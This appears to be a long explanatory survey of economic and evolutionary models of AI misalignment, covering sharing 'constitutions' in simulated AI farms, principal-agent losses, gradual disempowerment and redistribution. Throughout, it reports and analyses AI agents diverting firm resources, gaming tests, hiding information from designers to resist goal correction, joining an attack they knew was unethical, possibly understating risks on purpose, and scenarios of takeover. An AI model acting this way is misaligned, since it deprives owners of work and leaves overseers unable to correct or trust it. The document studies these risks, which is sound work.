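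Suppose 90% of farms are "enforcers", which give half their beer to people and trade only with other enforcers. An enforcer finds a willing partner 90% of the time and keeps half a unit of beer, so it has 0.45 units on average for expansion. A selfish farm keeps all its beer but finds a partner only 10% of the time, which leaves it with 0.1 units, so the enforcers easily outcompete it. If 40% of farms are selfish, however, a selfish farm has 0.4 units for expansion and an enforcer has 0.3. Selfish farms take over once they exceed a third of the population, so enforcers need more than two thirds to win.

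A rule against trading with selfish farms isn't enough by itself to keep them out. A farm that shares but trades with anyone does at least as well as one that enforces the rule, so the rule can gradually disappear, and selfish farms can then invade. Chassang shows that enforcers can repel a small invasion if they also refuse to trade with any farm that doesn't follow the same rule they do.

Even this fails if new variants keep appearing, because the selfish farms eventually pass the tipping point by chance, and crossing back is harder. In a simplified version where enforcers give away 10% of their output, they hold a population of ten farms about 28% of the time in the long run, and a population of 100 farms about 0.003% of the time.

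Chassang tested the rules with 100 farms run by a language model, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, over 100 rounds. He ran each starting constitution ten times.

| Starting constitution | People's share of the beer | Beer people received | Trades that went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give people at least half | 14% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Also refuse partners that don't share | 22% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Also refuse partners that lack such a rule | 27% | 3,472 | 76% |

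The strictest constitution gave people the largest share but hardly any more beer than the second, because the farms brewed less when trades were refused. By the last 20 rounds, people's share had fallen to about 6% under all three constitutions. The farmers rarely turned openly against people. They revised their constitutions after each round, and notes about which seeds grew best gradually replaced or weakened the promise to share. To keep the experiment cheap, Chassang replaced 40% of the farms every round and had the model rewrite principles often, so the results don't indicate how long such a decline would take elsewhere.

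His remedy is a "pragmatic" enforcer. While its own kind is a large enough majority, it shares and refuses trades. When it is in the minority, it trades with everyone and keeps all its beer, so it loses nothing to selfish farms. With suitable thresholds, this type survives repeated mutation in the model, and in the simulation it maintained a higher level of sharing for longer than the other constitutions.

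The obvious drawback is that people get nothing whenever the pragmatic farms are in the minority. While in the minority, a pragmatic farm behaves exactly like a selfish one, so its partners have to trust that its constitution describes what it will do later. Chassang's remedy therefore needs readable software, just as Ely and Szentes's prices do. The problem is also harder than keeping cheats out of a human community, because groups of people that punish cheats often prosper as a result, while AIs that share with people expand more slowly than they could.

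### When breeding turns into evolution

In 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems that can undergo evolution. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), such systems might cause a major transition in evolution, of which there have been only seven or eight in nearly 4 billion years. Brooks (2026), in *Evolvable AI*, highlights the paper's "ecosystem scenario", in which AI variants compete and replicate without oversight.

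Boudry discusses the paper in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026). He and Friederich had already accepted that superintelligent AIs would be a grave danger if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision. They and Hendrycks therefore agree on the danger of unsupervised evolution, but disagree about whether selection would start to harm people while humans still supervise AI reproduction.

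Farm animals differ in how easily they go feral. Most commercial turkeys are so heavy-breasted that they can't mate without a farmer's help, so an escaped flock leaves no descendants. Escaped pigs can breed without help, and the United States has millions of feral ones. An AI is more like the turkey if it needs a company's data centre and engineers to make each copy, and more like the pig if it can rent computers and copy itself onto them. Unlike farmers, AI developers can store an old model and return to it unchanged, if they still control the computers.

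Supervision also has to keep pace with reproduction. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* finds that alignment established under human control can disappear once control ends, and that it disappears faster when there are more AI generations per human generation. Suppose aligned AIs start as 99.9% of the population and their numbers shrink by 1% per generation relative to the others. They fall to half the population after about 690 generations, which is 57 years if a generation takes a month and less than two years if it takes a day.

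People could slow or reverse this by rewarding only aligned AIs, so that alignment still helped an AI to multiply. Rewarding all AIs equally wouldn't work, because the aligned ones would spend resources helping people and get nothing extra for it. People would therefore have to be able to tell which AIs were aligned, and offer them something they couldn't get more cheaply elsewhere.

Control over which software runs may not be enough either, because ideas can spread among AIs whose software stays the same. Chassang notes that the reports on the Hugging Face attack don't suggest that the agents copied themselves. He thinks it plausible that ideas multiplied instead, as agents with access to message boards and visible successes persuaded others to join them. Such selection needs no new machines, and in this case it would have had to happen in less than a week.

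## AI agents that work for firms but pursue their own aims

AI agents with their own aims could keep doing the jobs people give them while using some of a firm's resources for themselves. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. A principal, such as a firm's owner, delegates work to an agent who wants something different and whom she can't always watch.

### A manager with a private jet

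In 2001, the American conglomerate Tyco paid about half the cost of a $2 million birthday party on Sardinia for the wife of its chief executive, Dennis Kozlowski. A jury later convicted him of stealing from the company.

Most cases are smaller and legal. Suppose a manager can use a private jet that costs the firm $100,000 a year and is worth $40,000 to him. A bonus of 10% of profits won't stop him, because the jet costs him only $10,000 in lost bonus. A bonus above 40% would, but if the firm makes $1 million a year, that bonus would cost the owner more than $400,000. She might do better to pay an auditor $30,000 to check his travel.

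Agency loss is what an owner loses because a delegate pursues his own aims. Here it is $100,000 if she tolerates the jet and $30,000 if the auditor stops him from using it. Competition between managers can also reduce the loss. If an equally good manager would accept $40,000 less in salary for a job with a jet, tolerating the jet costs her only $60,000.

Selling the firm to the manager would solve the problem, because he would then bear the whole cost of the jet. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) explain in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that this works if the agent can afford the price and doesn't mind the risk. But selling firms to AI agents would give them the property that people were supposed to live on.

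### Whether smarter delegates cost more

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes how people could lose control to AI systems that mostly do their jobs. The systems become very good at achieving goals that people can measure quickly, and this leads them away from what people want. For example, an automated police force might reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints instead of preventing crime. At first, people notice and correct the measures. As the economy becomes more complicated, they need AI to make the corrections too, and systems that pursue the old measures resist. People might not agree that anything is wrong, partly because they would be getting richer for a while.

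Some systems might also seek influence. Testing wouldn't remove them, because they would do well in tests to win more work. They might behave well until a war or cyberattack left people unable to recover from many failures at once. In an interview with AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined delegating work to 100 billion AI "employees" and argued that by then almost everyone doing anything in the world would oppose undoing the change.

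Hanson replies in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that a large body of research on human agents doesn't support this fear. He expects agency losses to grow roughly in proportion to the work delegated. Suppose agents produce 100 units and their owners lose 10, keeping 90. If better agents produce 1,000 and the loss stays at 10%, the owners keep 900. They would be worse off than before only if the loss exceeded 91%.

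According to Hanson, researchers have found that agents cause more trouble when they can hide more of what they do, when they can coordinate, when they are harder to replace and when results are noisier. Researchers haven't found that smarter agents cause more trouble, all else being equal. But a more capable AI could hide more, and copies of one model might coordinate easily, though copies are also easy to replace.

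Christiano's scenario could happen without a sharp rise in agency losses, because AIs could save what they take. If they took 2% of what people own every year and invested it at the same return, people's share of wealth would halve in about 34 years and fall to 13% in a century. Hanson accepts that AIs could earn, save and eventually control most capital, but he treats this as a separate concern from agency losses.

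### A twelve-year-old king

Hanson asks readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs agents to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He doubts that choosing smarter agents would leave the child worse off.

A capable regent was good for a child king as long as he had nothing better to gain by replacing him. When Edward V became king of England at twelve in 1483, his uncle Richard, who had governed the north capably for Edward's father, swore loyalty to him and became his protector. Within three months, Richard had taken the crown, and Edward and his younger brother disappeared from view that summer. Henry III became king at nine in 1216. His regent, William Marshal, one of the ablest soldiers of the time, defeated an invading French army and kept the throne for him. Unlike Richard, Marshal had no claim to the throne himself.

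Most economic models of agency leave out Richard's option of overthrowing his principal. They assume that courts enforce contracts, so the most an agent can do is shirk or pad his expenses. They also rarely include an agent far more capable than the principal. Both may be perfectly rational, and the principal usually knows every action open to the agent. An owner may not see whether her manager took the company jet, but she knows that he could. If she didn't realize that he could also pledge the pension fund as security for a loan, she would have no reason to forbid it.

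So the modest losses in these models are only weak evidence about AIs that could think of things their owners can't, and they aren't evidence of disaster either. Patients couldn't list most of the options open to their surgeons, yet most patients come to no harm. But other surgeons can judge the work, and courts can punish bad surgeons. If only AIs could judge another AI's work, people would have to rely on those AIs' reports. People could also refuse to use agents they couldn't hold to an agreement, as long as they could still manage without them.

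### When a more capable agent does worse

Since Hanson's post, computer scientists have published models in which greater capability does make things worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study one in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, where an agent's goal includes only some of the things its principal values. They identify the conditions under which pursuing that goal endlessly drives the principal's welfare arbitrarily low.

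For example, suppose a delivery firm has 100 hours of work to divide between speed and safety, and the owner's payoff is the hours spent on speed multiplied by the hours spent on safety. She starts with 20 hours on speed and 80 on safety, for a payoff of 1,600, and hires an agent whose only goal is speed. If the agent can move only 30 hours from safety to speed, her payoff rises to 2,500. If it can move 60, her payoff is 1,600 again. If it can move 79, her payoff falls to 99.

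Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a related result for agents that pursue a fixed goal defined by outcomes. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe with almost any such goal, while one that acts at random is harmless. In their example, an incompetent AI that maintains the software for an electricity grid would struggle to get its changes accepted, so it couldn't do much damage. Designing a safe goal would take an impractical amount of information about what people want, but limiting the agent's abilities by the right amount would avoid the catastrophe and still produce something valuable.

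These results contradict Hanson's claim that nobody has found smarter agents to be worse, but only when the agent's goal stays fixed. The owner of the delivery firm could change the agent's goal once she saw safety declining, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that such updates help. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether people could keep correcting agents' goals, which Christiano doubts.

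### What a contract leaves out

An owner can't prevent every problem in advance because she can't write a complete contract, which would specify what the agent gets for every action in every situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, which doesn't mention hurricanes or rotten peas. Contracts have such gaps because nobody thinks of everything, writing it all down costs too much, and a court can't check some of the facts. Human contracts work anyway because custom and law supply the missing terms, and both sides know that the buyer needn't pay for rotten peas.

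Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designers leave gaps in the goals they give AI, much as people leave gaps in contracts. OpenAI once rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and the system circled targets to collect points instead of finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore suggest building AI that can use shared norms to fill such gaps, as people do.

Language models have since learned a great deal about those norms, but knowing a norm isn't enough to make an agent follow it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face recognized that the attack was unethical and joined in anyway. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that an AI might also hide information from its designers if it expected them to use it to change the AI's goal, which would make correction harder.

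The law fills some gaps in contracts with a duty of loyalty. A purchasing manager who takes a secret commission from a supplier generally has to hand it over to his employer, even if his contract doesn't mention commissions. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) draws on both economics and this body of law to analyse AI agents. But a duty to hand over secret profits can't be enforced against an agent that can hide them or has already used them up.

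### Whether prices can restrain an AI agent

Market prices might control AI agents if contracts can't. In Pinter's model, an AI agent divides a firm's computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as making software pass its tests without doing what the firm needs. The agent also values the firm's profit, perhaps because revenue pays for its computing. The owner knows the agent's aims but can't control how it uses the capacity.

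Let b be the amount of capacity it diverts. Its reward from the unauthorised task is ψ × ln(1 + b/b₀), where ψ measures how much it values the task and b₀ how slowly the extra reward tails off. If it diverts anything, it continues until

m × marginal profit = ψ/(b₀ + b).

Marginal profit is the profit the firm would gain from one more unit of useful work, and m is the share of its profit that the firm expects to keep after possible losses. The right-hand side is the reward from diverting one more unit.

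Suppose marginal profit is fixed at 1, ψ = 3 and b₀ = 1. If the firm expects to keep all its profit (m = 1), then 1 + b = 3 and the agent diverts 2 units. If m falls to 0.75, then 1 + b = 4 and it diverts 3. If ψ were 1 or less, the agent would divert nothing at m = 1. An agent can therefore have a misaligned goal and still behave well, because misbehaving costs it too much profit.

In the full model, marginal profit depends on how much agents across the economy divert. When they divert more, firms have less useful AI for people to work with, so firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages and scarcer AI make the remaining useful work more profitable. If marginal profit rises from 1 to 1.2, the agent in the example cuts its diversion from 2 units to 1.5.

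In Pinter's main example, halving useful capacity lowers the wage by 13% and raises marginal profit by 74%. The lower wage accounts for only a small part of that rise, since marginal profit would have risen by 59% even at the old wage. Workers still bear part of the cost of other people's misaligned agents, because they are paid less.

Diversion also raises the chance of a loss that hits all firms, for instance because agents attack systems that many firms share. The loss reduces profits, but the agent still gets its reward for passing the tests. The more likely a loss is, the less the agent gains from useful work. With marginal profit at 1.2 and m at 0.75, the agent diverts 2.33 units. In this case, the risk of a common loss increases diversion by more than prices reduce it.

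### A second, worse equilibrium

If this feedback is strong, each agent may divert a lot because it expects the others to. In one illustrative example, where a common loss destroys 99% of output, Pinter finds three equilibria. The last three columns follow from his formulas.

| Capacity diverted | Output before any loss (100 = no diversion) | Chance of a common loss | Share of profit that firms expect to keep |
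|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 99 | 14% | 86% |
| 35% | 92 | 83% | 18% |
| 87% | 66 | 99% | 2% |

The middle equilibrium, at 35% diversion, is unstable. If agents expect slightly more diversion than that, they divert even more than they expected, and diversion keeps rising until it reaches 87%. Even the best equilibrium carries a 14% chance of losing almost everything.

A small change in the agents' goals can also have a large effect. In this example ψ is 0.023. If it rose above about 0.027, only the worst equilibrium would remain, and diversion would jump from about 15% of capacity to about 90%. If agents then kept expecting high diversion, ψ would have to fall below about 0.017 for diversion to come back down.

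These results depend on how severe the loss is. Pinter gives a condition that guarantees a single equilibrium, and his example would satisfy it if a common loss destroyed half of output instead of 99%.

The agents must also care about profit. If the agent in the simple case gave profit a tenth as much weight, it would divert all 29 of its units instead of 2. The agents in the model also don't save what they divert or use it to gain power, so prices that limit diversion wouldn't necessarily stop the gradual loss of control that Christiano describes.

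### Too much AI, or too little

In an economy with one sector, Pinter finds that firms install too much AI. When they all expand, wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and leads agents to divert more. The extra diversion makes a common loss more likely, which encourages still more diversion. No single firm is large enough to take these effects into account. In his example, firms install 1 unit of capacity, while 0.86 would be best for people. (This holds where the risk feedback is weak enough for the equilibrium to be stable.)

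The result can reverse when there are two sectors. Suppose customers need both software and devices. If device makers install more AI, software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises, so software agents return some of their capacity to useful work. In Pinter's example, agents divert 61% of capacity in the first sector and 0.25% in the second. An extra unit of capacity raises total diversion by about 0.63 units if added to the first sector, but lowers it by about 0.02 if added to the second. People would therefore gain from a little more AI in the second sector. The effect disappears if buyers can easily replace one product with the other.

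This complicates a tax on AI capacity, because in the example a small tax on the first sector helps people while a small tax on the second harms them. An equal small tax on both still helps, as it did in all 27 combinations of ψ that Pinter tried. A regulator who couldn't tell the sectors apart would do better to tax both equally than to guess which one to tax.

Owners can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make cheating less rewarding. If verification lowers ψ from 3 to 2.4 in the simple case, diversion falls from 2 units to 1.4. But if all firms do this, they produce more and compete for workers, so wages rise and useful work becomes less profitable. If marginal profit falls from 1 to 0.96, diversion rises back to 1.5. Firms would buy slightly too much verification if there were no common risk, because each ignores its effect on wages, but with common risk they may buy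 too little. In the one-sector model, moving a little money from new AI capacity into verification helps people because it reduces risk without reducing useful output.

Putting many firms' agents under one provider could help or harm. The provider would have reason to divert less because a common loss hurts all its clients, but also reason to divert more because diversion holds down their wage bills. Independent agents ignore both effects, so they aren't always safer than coordinated ones.

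Workers can be worse off even when diversion falls. In a version of the model where AI takes over more tasks, the share that still needs human labour falls from 65% to 55%. Useful AI work becomes more profitable, so diversion falls from 11% of capacity to 7% and output rises by 5%, but wages fall by 11%.

### Parameters that came from language models

To see which of these outcomes was plausible, Pinter asked language models to estimate the main parameters for a hypothetical group of 10,000 software firms. He collected three answers each from a Claude, a Gemini, a GPT and a Grok model, though he couldn't verify the exact versions. The resulting values are the models' estimates, not measurements of what AI agents do.

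The central answers imply a single equilibrium, in which agents divert between 1% and 7% of capacity and the yearly chance of a common loss is between 0.1% and 1.3%. Given the models' estimates of how bad such a loss would be, the expected loss is less than 0.25% of output a year. But Pinter had in effect asked how much agents would divert if there were no common risk, so the low diversion mostly reflects the answers he put into the calculation. The calculation adds only that common risk raises diversion by at most 0.13 percentage points.

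The AI models also supplied 36 scenarios, two of which imply probabilities of a common loss of about 68% and 83%. Another reason for caution is that Pinter was asking AI systems how far to trust AI systems, and a misaligned one might have deliberately given a low number. He suggests estimating the economic model from data on how much capacity agents divert and how they respond when firms' reward rules and market prices change.

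## Governments and firms that no longer need people

People could lose most of their influence even if AI agents did exactly what firms and governments asked. Rulers and employers treat people well partly because they need people's work, taxes or military service. If machines supplied all of these, people could lose influence without any AI robbing or attacking them.

Suppose a government collects 100 a year, of which 60 depends on its citizens' work, and spends 30 on schools, clinics and pensions. If it cancelled that spending and people stopped working in protest, it would save 30 and lose 60. After automation, it collects 1,000, of which only 20 depends on citizens' work. The same services now take 3% of revenue instead of 30%, but cancelling them would save 30 and cost at most 20. The government can afford the services more easily and has less reason to provide them. (Elected politicians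 would still have to worry about losing office, and some rulers would keep paying out of decency.)

Being needed helps people only if they can withhold what others need. About nine in ten residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are foreigners, who do most of the work and can't vote. Citizens, whose work matters far less to the economy, get generous benefits and well-paid government jobs. An employer can replace a migrant who strikes, so being needed as a group has done migrants little good.

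### From wages to culture to the state

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to the economy, culture and the state. Consumers influence the economy by spending money, which most of them earn by working. Household spending makes up about 70% of US output, and about 60% of output goes to labour. Firms that let AI choose suppliers and investments would outpace firms that waited for human approval. Firms also don't owe AI workers a minimum wage or pay payroll taxes on them. Once people expect machines to take over a job, they have less reason to train for it, which speeds up the change. Strikes then lose their force, and so do boycotts, because people buy a smaller share of output. In the milder outcome, people grow richer while their share of spending shrinks, but in the worse one they can't afford necessities.

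Ideas and customs have so far needed people to spread them. A belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them, which limited the damage. AI systems can write, recommend and repeat ideas, so a harmful idea could keep spreading however much it harmed people. An early and fairly harmless example is "Sydney", a volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and even models from other companies now easily adopt the personality.

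Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. Police officers may not want to fire on a crowd that includes their neighbours. An AI police force might have no such reluctance, and it could also predict and prevent protests. Rivalry between countries pushes governments to adopt such systems. Elections might continue, but voters would have less influence if AI systems drafted the laws and advised politicians on which ones to pass.

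A loss in one area can speed up losses in the others. Firms that profit from AI can spend more on lobbying and advertising. People who lose their wages may turn to the state for support, which gives the state power over them just as it stops needing their taxes.

This kind of feedback can stop before people lose all their influence. Suppose people lose 10 points of economic influence, and each point lost in the economy or in politics causes a loss of half a point in the other. The losses settle at about 13 points in the economy and 7 in politics. If each point causes a loss of 0.9 instead, they settle at about 53 and 47. The process continues until nothing is left only if each point causes a loss of at least one more. Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses in one area cause losses in the other, but they don't measure how strong these effects are. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026),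 a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they also assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while people were still needed for some essential work, they would keep some of their influence.

A state that needs people may also respond by controlling them. Kulveit and colleagues cite the political scientist Agustina Paglayan to support the idea that mass schooling came from the state's dependence on citizens. But she found that governments often expanded primary schooling after civil wars to teach obedience.

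### Firms that trade mainly with one another

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes a scenario in which the economy stops serving people. Companies adopt software that manages staff, then software that writes software, and the companies that automate most win the most business. Automated firms in mining, construction, electricity and manufacturing find it fastest to deal with one another, and they form a "production web" that doesn't need human workers. For years, people enjoy cheap goods and generous retirement packages. Regulators can't follow what the firms are doing, and countries with strict rules fall behind those with loose ones. Eventually the firms use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

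Competition rewards whichever firm automates further, so the outcome doesn't depend on which jobs firms automate first or on any particular company. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, add that the firms' AI systems pursue a vague mixture of profit, size, market share and status, which they learned by imitating human executives.

One objection is that these firms would have to be misaligned with their own shareholders. Shareholders need food and air, so an AI that served them would secure both before building another factory, and would warn the board if competition was leading to disaster. Critch replies that boards would tell their AI executives to stop consulting them because consultation slowed the company down. Every board might prefer that all companies slow down together, but a company that did so alone would fall behind its competitors, and competition law might forbid an agreement.

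This answer is more convincing for supervision than for dividends. Suppose rival firms grow by 20% a year. A firm whose dividends cut its growth to 19% is still about two thirds as large as its rivals after 50 years. A firm that waits for human approval and grows by only 10% is about 1% as large. So firms could afford to support people long after they stopped waiting for human approval. The disaster in Critch's example happens only if the AI systems also stop acting in shareholders' interests, which could happen gradually if nobody checked. Even firms that served their shareholders perfectly would owe nothing to people without shares.

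### Oil income and democracy

Some governments already depend little on their taxpayers because oil revenue funds them. The political scientist Michael Ross compared data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). Countries whose oil exports were large relative to their economies were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and several other differences. He found some support for three explanations: oil lets governments keep taxes low and buy support, it pays for police and soldiers, and it brings growth without the education and office work that help people organize.

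Such comparisons can mislead, because a country may have been a dictatorship before anyone found oil there. Bad government can also keep other industries small, which makes oil a larger part of the economy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed each country over time, in some cases from 1800 to 2006, and compared oil producers with similar neighbours. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they found that greater reliance on oil and minerals did not lead to dictatorship in the long run and, if anything, was associated with slightly more democracy.

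Jørgen Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data in 2014 and found that oil had hindered transitions to democracy since about 1980. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit. Governments then nationalized the industry, so only the later period is a good test of what happens when rulers control the money. The economist Kevin Tsui used the timing and size of discoveries, which depend partly on luck. He estimated that finding 100 billion barrels, roughly what Iraq started with, left a country almost 20 percentage points less democratic after 30 years than its earlier trend implied.

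Oil probably has done political harm in recent decades, but even enormous discoveries had moderate effects on average. Most of the evidence is about oil helping dictatorships survive longer. There is much less evidence on whether it would make an established democracy collapse, which matters more for the countries that lead in AI.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine named their 2025 essay series *The Intelligence Curse* after the "resource curse" of oil states. They argue that AI will give governments and companies an income that doesn't depend on people, so both will have less reason to spend on schools, health or wages. They don't consider this inevitable, since some oil states have treated their people well. They recommend making AI safe without putting it under central control, spreading it widely so that individuals can use it to earn a living, and strengthening democratic institutions.

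AI could weaken people's position more than oil does, because an oil state still needs human soldiers and officials. But AI could be harder for a government to seize than an oilfield, because an oilfield is in one place and millions of people could own computers that run AI.

### Soldiers, votes and pensions

Mass armies offer a second test, because governments needed ordinary men to fight. In 1918, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to many women over 30. Before the war, about 40% of those men could not vote. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied top inheritance tax rates in 19 countries from 1816 to 2000 and found that mass mobilization for war raised them, while extending the vote had little effect by itself. The top US income tax rate also rose, from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918.

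However, military service has often failed to bring political rights. More than a million Black Americans served in the Second World War, but Southern states kept most of their Black citizens from voting until Congress intervened in 1965. The Soviet Union mobilized over 30 million people and gave them no real choice at elections. Conversely, women in New Zealand won the vote in 1893 without fighting in any war.

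The pensions of Union veterans show why votes matter after a government no longer needs people's service. The sociologist Theda Skocpol found that by 1910 about 28% of American men aged 65 or over were receiving federal pensions, mostly for service in the Civil War, which had ended 45 years earlier. Congress had made the pensions more generous over the decades because politicians competed for veterans' support. Former Confederate soldiers, who had fought against the federal government, received no federal pensions.

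Mass armies have already become less useful. In a study of 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000, Scheve, Stasavage and Massimiliano Onorato found that railways made huge armies practical and that precise long-range weapons later made them less attractive. The United States ended its draft in 1973, and most of western Europe followed. People kept the vote, and average social spending in rich countries rose from about 15% of output in 1980 to about 21% recently. This counts against the idea that rights disappear soon after the need that helped create them. But these governments still needed people's work and taxes, so the evidence covers only the declining need for soldiers, while machines might also replace workers.

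### Norway and the pensioners

Norway is the best example of a country that had democratic institutions before it had oil wealth. Men had the vote by 1898 and women by 1913, but the country didn't discover its first large oilfield until 1969. The government taxes oil profits at 78% and saves most of the money in a fund worth about $2 trillion, or about $360,000 per person. It aims to spend about 3% of the fund each year, which is nearly $11,000 per person. Norway remains one of the most democratic countries in the world.

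But Norway's government has always depended on its people's work and taxes. Most Norwegians work outside the oil industry, and the oil fund pays for only about a quarter of the government's budget. If machines produced almost everything, Norway's institutions would have to work without the support they now get from taxpayers and workers.

Pensioners are closer to that position, since they keep political power without working. Their case shows that votes can protect people whose work the state no longer needs. In the 2020 US presidential election, about three quarters of citizens aged 65 or over voted, compared with about half of those aged 18 to 24. Britain has promised since 2011 to raise its state pension each year by the highest of wage growth, inflation and 2.5%, though it suspended the link to wages in 2022.

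But they do so in countries where the government still depends on younger voters, who have their own reasons to protect the old. After 2010, the Greek parliament repeatedly cut pensions because the government needed loans and its foreign lenders demanded the cuts. Pensioners could still vote, but the government needed the lenders more. A government that relied on AI agents for its revenue and defence could face similar demands from those agents.

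### Growth with people in charge and without them

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, argue that keeping people in charge would hold back growth. An economy needs high-level decisions as well as factories, so adding machines helps only so much while slow human decision-makers are in charge. They define an AI takeover as the point where AI makes the most important decisions and people can no longer interfere. This could happen by force, or because firms and governments hand over decisions to keep up with rivals. Growiec and Prettner assume growth of 1.75% a year with people in charge and expect about 20% to 30% after a takeover. After ten years, an economy growing at 30% is nearly 14 times as large, compared with 19% larger at 1.75%.

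If they are right, a country that insists on human control soon falls far behind. They also expect one AI to eventually dominate the others by copying itself onto all available hardware and improving itself. But people might be able to make some important decisions without making all of them. An annual shareholder meeting, for example, hardly slows a company down. The difficulty is ensuring that shareholders understand what they are voting on and can enforce the result.

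Growiec and Prettner then calculate how much risk a benevolent planner would accept for faster growth, assuming that a misaligned AI kills everyone immediately. With growth of 30%, a discount rate of 3% and fairly high risk aversion, the planner accepts at most a 0.28% chance of misalignment. (Their text gives this as 0.0028%, but their table lists a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28%.) With somewhat lower risk aversion, the planner accepts up to 45%.

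The two answers differ so much because of how each measures the welfare that people get from consumption, C:

- fairly high risk aversion: 2 × (1 − 1/√C), which never exceeds 2
- lower risk aversion: ln C, which has no upper limit

C is consumption as a multiple of the minimum a person needs to survive. The published results imply that C is about 47,000 today. At that level, the first formula implies that people already have 99.5% of the welfare that unlimited wealth could give them, so almost no risk is worth taking. But actual average consumption is far lower. If it were 20 times subsistence, the same formula would put the acceptable risk at about 14%. The calculation supports spending heavily on safety, but the 0.28% figure deserves little weight.

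### Who would collect the taxes

If people stayed in control, they could share the gains in many ways. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) survey these policies in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. Unlike Korinek's work on subsistence incomes and land reservations, their survey concentrates on who owns the machines. They expect almost all income to go eventually to the owners of physical capital such as computers and robots. AI software would earn little in the long run because anyone with the hardware could run more copies. A tax on the use of AI models, often called a token tax, would therefore raise a shrinking share of national income.

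They favour two policies. A tax on capital could pay everyone a basic income that rises with the income from capital. Alternatively, "universal basic capital" would give everyone a share of capital that they could not sell. Selling permits to build computers and robots, and paying out the revenue, would work much like a capital tax. Taxes on consumption could help during the transition, but they would not cover output that AI systems used for their own purposes.

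Growiec and colleagues explicitly assume in their policy analysis that the risk of an AI takeover is avoided, but they also describe an economy in which AIs own capital alongside people. Inequality among people might fall in that economy, because AIs would capture most of the growth and people who own capital would miss out too.

Suppose capital earns $100,000 a year per person, and a 30% tax on those earnings funds a $30,000 payment to each person. If AIs come to own 80% of the capital and the state can tax only people's share of the earnings, the payment falls to $6,000, too little for someone who needs $20,000 to survive. If the state can also tax the AIs, the payment stays at $30,000. So the tax rate matters less than whether tax officials can find out what AIs own and seize it if the AIs refuse to pay. If AI systems also run the tax office, the police and the courts, the payment depends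 on whom those systems obey.

Even a human government can cut a payment that people regard as theirs. Alaska has paid residents a dividend from its oil revenue every year since 1982. In 2016, facing a budget deficit, the governor cut the dividend by about half, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court later ruled that he had the power to cut it. Alaskans could at least vote him out, and he abandoned his campaign for re-election in 2018. Universal basic capital would be harder to cancel than a cash payment because it gives people legal title to assets, though the Cherokees had legal title to their land and still lost it.

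### Acting before people lose their leverage

Voters could secure their position while governments still need them. They could spread ownership of AI hardware, as Norway spread its oil wealth through a public fund. They could also pass laws requiring human judges, human officers in control of weapons and human approval for important decisions, so that the state would still need people. This is the strongest reply to the argument about lost influence, because the people who would make these rules still have jobs, votes and places in the army. The history of the vote after conscription also suggests that established rights can last for decades after the need that encouraged them has gone.

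However, voters may not see the danger in time. In the wage models, pay can rise for years before it falls, and living standards improve early in Critch's example. Rules that keep people involved also cost money. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more such a rule costs, the more firms will try to get around it, and that countries which adopt it alone may lose power to those that don't. They therefore expect limits on AI to be mostly a stopgap unless there is international agreement.

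Another reply is that each person could have an AI loyal to them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest such "AI delegates" as one way to strengthen human influence, and Drago and Laine also want AI that answers to individual users. A delegate could read a thousand-page bill overnight, find a million people the bill would harm, and negotiate on their behalf. This would answer the objection that people are too slow and too poorly informed to supervise an AI economy.

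AI delegates would help much less with people's loss of leverage, because even a skilled negotiator gets little for a client who has nothing to offer or withhold. The delegates would also have to be loyal, which brings back the problem of agents with their own aims, and the company running them could switch them off or change their instructions. They would be most useful while people still had votes and property to bargain with, so this approach also depends on acting early.
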